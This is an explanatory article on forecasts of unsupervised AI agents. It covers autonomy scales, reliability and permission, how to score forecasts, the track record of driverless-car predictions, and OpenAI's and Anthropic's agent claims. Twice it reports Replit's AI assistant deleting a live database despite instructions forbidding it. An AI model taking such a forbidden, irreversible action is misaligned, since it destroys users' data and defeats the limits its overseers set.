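# Forecasts of when AI agents will work without supervision

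## What does a forecast of agent autonomy predict?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. An agent asked to fix a bug, for example, opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Most of what agents do today is supervised work, meaning a person approves the steps, watches the run or checks the result before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, found that 73% of agent actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. In unsupervised work, the result takes effect without a person watching the run or checking the result.

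AI companies, researchers, market analysts and sceptics have predicted when agents will start working without supervision, and for how long at a time. Their dates differ by decades. Some of the difference comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but much of it arises because they use similar names for different events.

### One coding agent at several levels of autonomy

Coding makes the best example because agents have spread furthest there. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample.

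Suppose a shop's payment page rejects some valid postcodes, and its engineers use a coding agent to fix the bug. They can ask the agent to propose a change, in which case it reads the code and describes a fix, and an engineer decides what to do with the advice. They can ask it to make the change for approval, in which case it edits the code, runs the tests and submits the result to an engineer, who reads it before it goes live. Or they can let it ship the fix without review. The model, tools and bug can be the same in all three cases, but the engineers leave a different amount of the deciding and checking to the agent. An autonomy level is a step on a scale of how much they leave to it.

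Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work, by way of the levels that the car industry uses for driving automation. For agents, a common choice is the scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built around the role left to the user. Applied to the postcode bug, it looks like this:

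| Level | User's role | What happens with the postcode bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer does the work; the agent suggests lines of code on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They split the work, and the engineer can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks which postcode formats the shop wants to accept |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything, but asks for passwords and for a yes before it ships |
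| 5 | Observer | The agent ships the fix; the engineer can read the logs or hit an off-switch |

A forecast of "Level 4 agents by 2028" is meaningless unless the forecaster names the scale, because level numbers do not carry over from one scale to another. In the scale of Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares with Feng's, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", while in Feng's scale the human is the consultant, at level 3. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) also has five levels, but numbers them from 0 to 4.

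The word "alone" is also ambiguous. An agent might work for six hours without asking anybody anything, then submit its change to an engineer who reads every line before it goes live. The user was close to an observer during those six hours, but the work was still supervised because nothing reached a customer unread. A forecast that agents will "work alone for days" could therefore come true without any change in who checks the results.

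*Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents, in the strictest sense, appear in taxonomies but are not yet in operation. Agents do seem to handle small jobs unsupervised already. Anthropic's sample includes agents that send meeting reminders on their own, though Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff review such actions later in the process. So the interesting forecasts are about how long agents will work unchecked and how consequential that work will be.

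### Capability, reliability and permission

Three things have to change before the shop lets its agent ship work without review: capability (whether the agent can do the task at all), reliability (how often it does the task correctly), and permission (what people let it do unchecked). Forecasts tend to treat these as one, but any of them can change without the others.

A model can become more capable and still need supervision. If a new model can make a fix that no earlier model could, but gets it right in only six of ten attempts, an engineer still has to read all ten to find the four bad ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Its definition of reliability goes beyond success rate to include whether the agent copes when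 a tool fails or someone rewords the request, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much damage its failures do. The paper also measures consistency, which can be high even when skill is low. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60% success and 0.81 at 95%. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, the same as one that never fails.

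An agent can become more reliable without becoming more capable. Engineers could restrict it to one routine task, such as updating the version numbers of the software libraries they use, and add automatic tests that reject bad updates. Far fewer errors would get through without any change to the model. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, a less capable system can be highly reliable within its operating range.

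Users can change an agent's permissions with one click in a settings menu. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full auto-approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Some of that increase comes from people eventually changing a default they never liked. Experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the data come only from that product, but the basic observation is hard to dispute. Feng and colleagues make the same point about agent design, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before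 every action.

People can also allow agents to act on their own before the agents are reliable enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which the AI assistant of Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, publishes time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. Although given in hours, this figure measures how hard the tasks were, not how long the model ran or how long anyone left it alone. At the time of Anthropic's comparison, the median uninterrupted turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and even the longest one in a thousand lasted only about 42 minutes.

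### What makes a forecast scoreable

"This will be the year of agents" cannot be proved wrong because it doesn't define an event. The forecaster could claim success if companies launched many agent products, even if hardly anyone trusted them. To be scored, a forecast needs a defined event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is the stated test people will later use to judge it.

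The forecast "an 80% time horizon above 8 hours by 2030" describes an event in which the best agent succeeds four times in five at tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. It includes an approximate date, although "by 2030" could mean the start or the end of that year. It still lacks a probability and a named judge. A complete version would be something like: "70% likely that METR reports an 80% time horizon above 8 hours for a publicly available model before 1 January 2030." If that came true, it would settle a question about capability at one level of reliability on METR's tasks, but not whether any company lets an agent work unchecked for a day.

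Without a stated probability, nobody can tell a bold forecaster from a careful one. A standard way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecast of 6% scores about 0.004 if the event doesn't happen and 0.88 if it does.

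In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025 at the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tries to define what would fulfill this prediction. It interprets "powerful AI" as a system that could fully or almost fully automate AI research, the remote part of scientific research at any given company in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems are obviously incapable of any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Anthropic gave no probability and used both "we expect" and "could", so the post settles on about 50% as a fair interpretation and gives 6% as its author's own estimate. It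 then works backwards to earlier checkpoints, for example that by June 2026 AI should succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take an employee two weeks.

An outsider had to do all this work to make one sentence testable, and Anthropic can still say it meant something else.

Autonomy poses an extra difficulty because it has no standard test. Feng and colleagues sketch one in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a pass mark, it is rated level 5. If it falls short, it tries again with a person approving or rejecting its actions (level 4), then with the person giving advice (level 3), and so on with more help until it passes. A forecaster could use this test as a resolution criterion, but it measures the least help an agent needs, which depends on the agent's capability and reliability. Learning what people permit requires counting what they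 do, as Anthropic did with auto-approval.

### Forecasts that hold only if nobody slows down

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds. The best-known examples come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that the group's earlier forecasts were unclear about whether they allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention. The supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the authors were assuming there would be no such slowdowns. Since August 2026, all the group's dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

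Forecasting what will happen if nobody slows down is sensible, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nobody slows down, a 10% chance if somebody does, and a 50% chance of a slowdown. The overall chance that the milestone arrives by then is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%, or 35%. A newspaper that reports 60% without the condition gives readers a figure nearly double the forecaster's overall estimate.

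If a substantial slowdown occurs, the forecast is void. It can't be judged right or wrong, because nobody can rerun 2027 without the slowdown. But "substantial" is vague. A two-week pause at one company presumably doesn't count, while a year-long halt everywhere presumably does. For anything in between, a forecaster whose date has passed can claim, perhaps sincerely, that the slowdown was large enough to void the forecast.

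It is uncertain whether the condition will hold. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump oppose. The AI Futures Project itself urges an industry-wide pause. If the industry pauses, the group's forecast can't be scored.

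Predictions about nearer dates help because they can be checked sooner. In August, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. In November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic from which they derived a speed-up of 1.7 times. They counted this as a surprise for their model and shortened their timelines. The result is provisional because outsiders cannot check the 1.7 figure. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

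### The milestones forecasters name

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Those dates are 24 and 93 years after the survey. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, a change of definition can also easily double or triple the median forecast when timelines are short.

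These are the milestones that come up most often:

| Milestone | Who uses it | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
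| Full automation of AI research and development | Planned Obsolescence | Firing all technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25% |
| AI researcher | OpenAI | A model can make further progress on deep learning and alignment |
| Powerful AI | Anthropic | AI matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project, which also calls it AGI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
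| Artificial superintelligence | AI Futures Project | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An Automated Coder covers one kind of work inside one kind of company, while Top-Expert-Dominating AI covers nearly all work done at a desk. The AI Futures Project expects the general milestone to follow the narrow one, but the time between them is a separate forecast with its own uncertainty. So two forecasters can give dates years apart, one for coding and one for AGI, without disagreeing.

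Even a single milestone name can refer to two different thresholds. Planned Obsolescence distinguishes adequacy, when machines can just barely keep a field going without humans, from parity, when losing the machines would hurt more than losing the humans, and from supremacy, when removing the humans would speed things up. The Automated Coder in the table is a parity test, so human engineers might still be worth a great deal, only less than the AI. But *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the same milestone as an AI that replaces a project's entire coding staff, which, taken literally, is a much higher threshold.

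Press coverage mixes forecasts of agent autonomy with forecasts of other kinds of events. Mother Jones quotes three alarming statements from autumn 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, sees a reasonable chance that a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government comes within six months. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some evidence, naively read, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. The first statement is about a rate of progress, the second about a catastrophe and the third about a level of ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other things that people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI has some impact in the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

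Three of the milestones in the table (the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and the full automation of AI research and development) also depend on a choice that no company has to make. Nobody will fire every engineer to test whether the AI can do the work alone. Planned Obsolescence therefore expects adequacy in AI research to pass unnoticed, because no one would bother to hand research over to systems that could only just do it. The coding forecast could also be correct while the work is still supervised, since a company could have an Automated Coder and still have its engineers read every change before it ships.

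## How did the forecasts for driverless cars turn out?

The driverless car is the nearest precedent for unsupervised agents. In the 2010s, carmakers and technology companies predicted when cars would no longer need anyone behind the wheel, and most of the predicted years have passed.

The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) summarises the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE, an engineering standards body. At levels 0 to 2, a person drives or watches the road throughout. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the person must take over within about ten seconds of a request. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over as long as it stays within set conditions, such as one city's streets in good weather. A level 5 car can drive anywhere without needing a person to take over.

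Many forecasters gave dates without saying which level of automation they meant. Level 4 taxis now exist but level 5 cars don't, so the same forecast can look roughly right or badly wrong depending on the level.

### The dates that have passed

Elon Musk of Tesla has made the most forecasts. In 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed several of Musk's predicted dates in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, along with those of Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project and then ran the start-up Aurora. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) adds twenty forecasts that major executives made around 2017.

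| Who, and when | Forecast | What had happened by the date |
|---|---|---|
| Urmson, before 2019 | Driverless cars so plentiful by 2020 that his son won't need a licence | Teenagers still needed licences |
| Musk, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" for Teslas by 2017, with regulators' approval a year later | Neither |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | No such drive, by then or by May 2019 |
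| Musk, 2017 | People can sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Drivers still had to watch the road |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Teslas on the road in 2020 that need no one's attention | None; Tesla's first taxi service began in 2025, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat |
| Urmson, 2019 | Tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years | Waymo, the US leader, had 1,500 cars in May 2025 |
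| Executives, about 2017 | Twenty forecasts, 18 of them due by the end of 2025 | None of the 18 had come true |

Between 2015 and 2019, Musk moved his predicted date for full autonomy from 2017 to 2020. Throughout that period, the date was one or two years away.

Urmson did better than the table suggests. Brooks quotes him as expecting driverless cars to arrive "over the next 30 to 50 years" and treats this as an estimate for level 5. A reader's comment under the post gives a fuller version of the answer, in which Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years and then a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that grew out of the Google project, was selling about 50,000 driverless rides a week by May 2024. Urmson was right about when the service would start but overestimated the number of vehicles by a factor of ten or more.

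More recent forecasts are much more cautious. The World Economic Forum, working with Boston Consulting Group, expects only about 4% of new personal cars sold in 2035 to have level 4 features. It estimates that even a technological breakthrough would raise that share to only 7.5%. It is more hopeful about taxis and expects large driverless fleets in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035.

### Two forecasters who kept score

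Brooks published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to mark them every January until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. These are the ones about taxis:

| Brooks's 2018 prediction | No earlier than | State of things in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo offers more than this, though with remote staff |
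| Such services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached ten cities in early 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 |
| A service in one major city that picks up and drops off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |

Brooks's 2032 prediction looks clearly too pessimistic. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but he files it under "hemming and hawing" rather than marking himself wrong. His reason is that Waymo's cars can call on remote staff when they get stuck, and he says "driverless" originally meant no remote driver either.

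He has a point, since the companies did promise cars that needed no help. But in 2019, when Musk promised his million cars, Brooks set out his own test for an autonomous taxi. It had to have no human safety driver, members of the public had to choose the destination and pay, and it had to drive on ordinary streets among ordinary cars. Waymo passes that test today. (Brooks predicted that exactly zero Teslas would pass it on 31 December 2020, and was right. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, had offered to eat the million cars if they appeared.)

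A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" is also forgiving, because it is right if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Brooks gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him. Still, his predictions were much closer than the executives' were, and he made them when they were unfashionable.

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. His own probability was 60%, and he then made about a dozen similar bets because everyone he spoke to disagreed. He lost, as Phoenix was the only city that clearly counted. A 60% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

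Christiano thinks he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. One outcome can't settle that, since the lowest forecast always scores best when the event doesn't happen. But his next forecast gives some support to the idea that he was too early rather than badly wrong. In 2023 he guessed that ten of the fifty largest US cities would have the service by around the start of 2026. Waymo had five cities on 1 January 2026 and ten by March, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. The tenth was Orlando, which is among the fifty largest by metropolitan area but not by city limits. Waymo has since added Nashville and San Diego, which are among the fifty largest by either measure.

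His account also suggests that not everyone was wildly optimistic. The people he talked to in technology and academia mostly thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. Executives who announce dates are often raising money or selling cars. Judging the field by Brooks's list of twenty means judging it by those announcements, which the engineers may never have believed.

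### Driverless taxis at the end of 2026

Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). It sells more than 500,000 rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). It lets teenagers ride without an adult in eight places.

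Waymo's service is a real business, but a small one compared with ordinary ride-hailing. Uber handles over a million trips an hour, so it provides as many rides in less than half an hour as Waymo does in a week. Waymo's growth may also have slowed, since it said it was already providing 500,000 rides a week in March. In California, where the regulator publishes figures, rides from July to September were 3% below the previous quarter, although September set a monthly record of 1.53 million.

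The same filings give the best available evidence on remote help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in the quarter at which remote staff assisted a car. That is about four for every hundred rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. Brooks had written in January that the cars were believed to need a human "every few miles". The two figures may measure different things, because a count of stops could leave out questions that staff answer while the car is moving. But if the regulator's figure is even roughly complete, the cars need help much less often than he supposed.

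Tesla's position changed more than Waymo's during the year. Musk had promised a million driverless cars in 2019, but at the end of 2025 Tesla's Austin service was small and still had safety monitors in the cars on paid rides. By 20 August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be driving without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In September Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By November Tesla was running taxis around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

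In December, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this might include supervised driving. Waymo has passed 200 million. On 17 November, Texas's register of driverless cars listed 1,507 vehicles from Tesla and 1,321 from Waymo, according to *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) on Teslarati, a site devoted to Tesla news. The same article points out that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying anyone.

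Even so, one sceptical forecast about Tesla has already proved wrong. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, was years away from realistic deployment and might never come. By September, members of the public were riding in Cybercabs in Austin. He had also written that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered in the United States, and that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service. That prediction runs to 2036 but already looks doubtful. Tesla has also begun inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription, which would put a driverless car in private hands, as people imagined in the 2010s.

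Brooks's forecast about 50 cities is more likely to prove correct. He expected Waymo to finish 2026 with ten cities and thought it unlikely to quintuple that number in 2027. Waymo now has 15, so it would need to more than triple its total to reach 50.

Outside the United States, the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide also run paid services, and the World Economic Forum counts large deployments in selected Chinese cities. Other companies have dropped out. General Motors suspended its Cruise taxis in late 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and closed the service a year later.

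### Why the dates slipped

The oldest mistake in these forecasts was to treat a demonstration as a product. Brooks was at the 1987 conference where Ernst Dickmanns announced that his vehicle had driven itself at 90 km/h on the autobahn outside Munich. Waymo started taking passengers on freeways 38 years later, in 2025. A demonstration needs only one good run, often on a route the company has picked. In September, Waymo completed about 51,000 rides a day in California. If one in a thousand went badly, there would be 51 bad rides a day.

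Driverless cars tend to fail in unusual situations. When a reader praised Tesla's motorway driving, Brooks replied that average performance doesn't include performance on "edge cases", the rare situations that a system has hardly encountered before, and that these delayed deployment. In the past year, Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, into flooded streets and through closed construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Brooks himself had to stand in front of a Waymo car three times to stop it squeezing past a delivery truck outside his house while a nine-foot load stuck out of the back of the truck.

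A rare event can also hit every car at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm first. Waymo had enough staff to handle these requests on an average day or during a small outage. This time the fleet met more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

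Even a company with a safe car has trouble proving that it is safe. Human drivers in the US cause roughly one death every 80 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, the chance of it driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*n*/80 million). That chance falls below 5% when *n* reaches about 240 million, so a company would need that many miles without a single death to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that its cars are safer than people by this measure. Waymo has driven a little over 200 million miles in its whole history. Tesla's 10 million miles provide almost no evidence about its death rate. Each big software update also weakens the evidence from older miles, because it arguably makes the car a different driver.

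Minor crashes happen more often, so their rate can be measured sooner. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California from July to September, counting any contact at all. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. The total can still alarm people when the rate is falling. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

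Regulators then have to decide how much evidence is enough. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 because of trouble in construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to deal with it, and returned to freeways at the end of July. In November three of its cars drove into another closed construction zone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November until it proves it has fixed the problem, and Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

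The technology was at least partly responsible for the delay, since the regulator's ban followed a failure that Waymo had already tried to correct. But rules can also limit driverless services independently of the technology. Tesla runs its taxis in Dallas with nobody in the driver's seat, while its service in the San Francisco Bay Area is still supervised, and as of March it lacked the California permits for fully driverless operation. In the World Economic Forum's analysis, hostile regulation after serious accidents is the biggest threat to level 4 sales and could cut the baseline forecast of 4% by 3.5 percentage points.

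Each new city also adds costs. Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before it opens anywhere. It has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars. It pays tow-truck drivers to collect stranded cars, and it pays gig workers about $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Nearly half the miles it drove in California last quarter had no passenger aboard, and Hubbard finds that the need for remote help rises with miles driven, including unpaid ones. Driverless taxis were going to save money mainly by removing the driver's wage, but some of that saving now goes to the people who do this other work.

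### How far the comparison with agents holds

In 2019 Brooks used the slow progress of driverless cars to argue that human-level AI was further off than people thought. He reasoned that an AI with all human abilities could drive, so it couldn't arrive before driverless cars did. If level 5 cars were 30 to 50 years away, human-level AI was at least that far away.

The argument holds for an AI that can do everything a person can. It doesn't apply to agents, because a coding agent never has to drive. Christiano adds that driving could easily be as hard to automate as engineering or science, or harder, because humans evolved to see and react quickly and so don't notice how difficult that is. On that view, it wouldn't be surprising if an AI could write good software before it could drive through a construction zone.

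Andrej Karpathy, who used to run AI at Tesla, has also treated self-driving as a case study for general AI. He calls the slow climb in reliability the "march of nines". The comparison is useful, but several of the causes above work differently for software.

The biggest difference between driverless cars and AI agents is that software is easier to copy. Waymo has to buy cars, fit sensors and open cities one at a time, while an AI company can offer a new model to every customer on the day of release. If agents became reliable enough to work unchecked, they could spread in months, whereas Waymo took years to get from Phoenix to 15 cities. Some setup work would remain, since somebody has to adapt the agent to each business's files, software and unwritten rules.

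Many mistakes in software can also be undone. If the agent from the previous section ships a bad fix to the postcode form, an engineer can restore the old version in minutes, but nobody can undo an injury to a pedestrian. Christiano argues that a driver makes many snap judgements with no chance to review them, while a programmer can write tests and reread the code before anyone uses it. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect the need for reliability to delay the automation of most jobs as much as it delayed driverless cars. This argument is good for code but weaker elsewhere. An agent can't recall a payment to a fraudster or an email to the wrong client, and Replit's assistant deleted a live database.

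Supervised agents are also worth paying for. A self-driving taxi with a safety driver saves no wages and costs more than an ordinary taxi, but an engineer who reviews an agent's code may finish sooner than one who writes it all. AI companies can therefore earn money while their agents are still not fully reliable, a stage Cruise did not survive. However, their customers have less reason to hurry to remove supervision, because they already get much of the benefit with a person checking the work.

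Other differences make agents the harder case. Driving is one task with three main controls (steering, power and brakes), while office work is thousands of tasks. Everyone agrees on what a crash is, but a contract with a bad clause looks like any other contract, and the mistake may surface two years later or never. California can publish collisions per million miles for Waymo. No such figure exists for market research or bookkeeping, so it's hard to see how an agent's maker would prove that its failures are rare. Most offices also have no equivalent of the Department of Motor Vehicles, so businesses can let agents work unchecked much sooner than a city could admit driverless taxis, and on much weaker evidence.

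Thousands of copies of one model also share its blind spots, so they can all get stuck at the same time, as Waymo's cars did when the traffic lights went out. If a business plans for one employee to help fifty agents, assuming they will get stuck at different times, all fifty could need her help on the same morning.

The people closest to driverless cars told Christiano his odds were too high, but he noticed that AI researchers erred toward more optimism than his own. In 2023 he gave roughly a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would matter as much to the economy as cheap simulations of human experts would, and the researchers he most respected thought that was too low. They may know something that outsiders don't, but many of them work for companies that are raising money on the strength of such forecasts, as car executives were doing in 2017.

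## What have AI companies promised about autonomous agents, and what came of it?

AI companies hedge their dates more than car executives did. Musk promised a million driverless Teslas in 2020, and anyone could count them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, and it isn't obvious what to count. These are the main claims from OpenAI and Anthropic:

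| Who, and when | Claim | Due | State of things at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024 | AI will climb five levels, from chatbots to whole organisations | No dates | Can't be scored |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents arrived; Altman dates their economic effect to about the deadline |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
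| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Probably missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Window still open |
| Altman, October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant is "plausible" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition and measurements |
| Altman, October 2025 | A "legitimate AI researcher" is "plausible" | March 2028 | Not due |

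### OpenAI's ladder and the agents of 2025

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale, which Bloomberg reported. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a person, agents, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI placed itself at level 1 and thought it was close to level 2.

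OpenAI's ladder resembles the levels of driving automation, which depend on who has to watch the road, but its levels depend on what the AI can do. A company could reach any of them while its staff still checked every result.

Even OpenAI's level 3, agents, has two definitions. The document that Bloomberg reproduced defines agents as "systems that can take actions". Any program that edits a file for its user would meet that definition. The business news site PYMNTS, also relying on Bloomberg, describes them as systems that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. OpenAI could have claimed in 2025 to have met the first, easier definition while still working toward the second.

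Altman's forecast for 2025 is similarly loose. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Intelligence Revolution* (2025), he believed the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) reported this as a prediction of AGI in 2025. Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but he gave the 2025 date in a separate sentence about agents.

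A month later, Altman (2025) described a future software engineering agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. He expected it to need "lots of human supervision and direction".

Agents arrived in 2025, and in June Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that they had. Their effect on companies' output is harder to date. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported his view that AI had reached "major economic utility" over the previous few months, which would put the change at about the end of 2025. That would be an impressive result for a forecast of this kind, but it relies on Altman's own judgement, and he had said only that the change "may" happen, so a miss would not have proved him wrong. He also said agents would "very soon" be trusted with tasks lasting days or weeks, but gave no date.

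### The automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented these as internal goals and said the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates. A company can sensibly set a target it has a 30% chance of meeting, so a goal isn't quite a forecast.

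On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, a research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

The claim is believable on that definition. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. OpenAI doesn't seem to have shortened the tasks to meet its goal, because in March Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) had already said they would take a few days. However, Heaven described the goal as an "autonomous" intern, and by September the definition described an intern working under human direction.

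OpenAI's own data show how much direction the agent needed. The company used an AI classifier to estimate how long each of its researchers' tasks would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over six months, in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4–8 hours, someone stepped in at least once to correct, take over or rescue the work. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so tasks lasting a few days presumably needed even more help.

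This figure covers only the successes. If agents succeeded at a hypothetical 60% of the 4–8 hour tasks, and more than half of those successes involved an intervention, then agents completed fewer than 30% of all the tasks correctly without one. But the figure could overstate how much help the agents needed, because a researcher might step in to save time when the agent would have succeeded anyway.

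OpenAI also reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a bad idea adds a full workday to the total. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had much more computing power.

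The decline in requests for technical help is more convincing. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI attributes this to agents, which suggests that they have replaced some human help with troubleshooting. But high-level planning remained a minimal share of agents' output, and in November OpenAI still described their performance as uneven.

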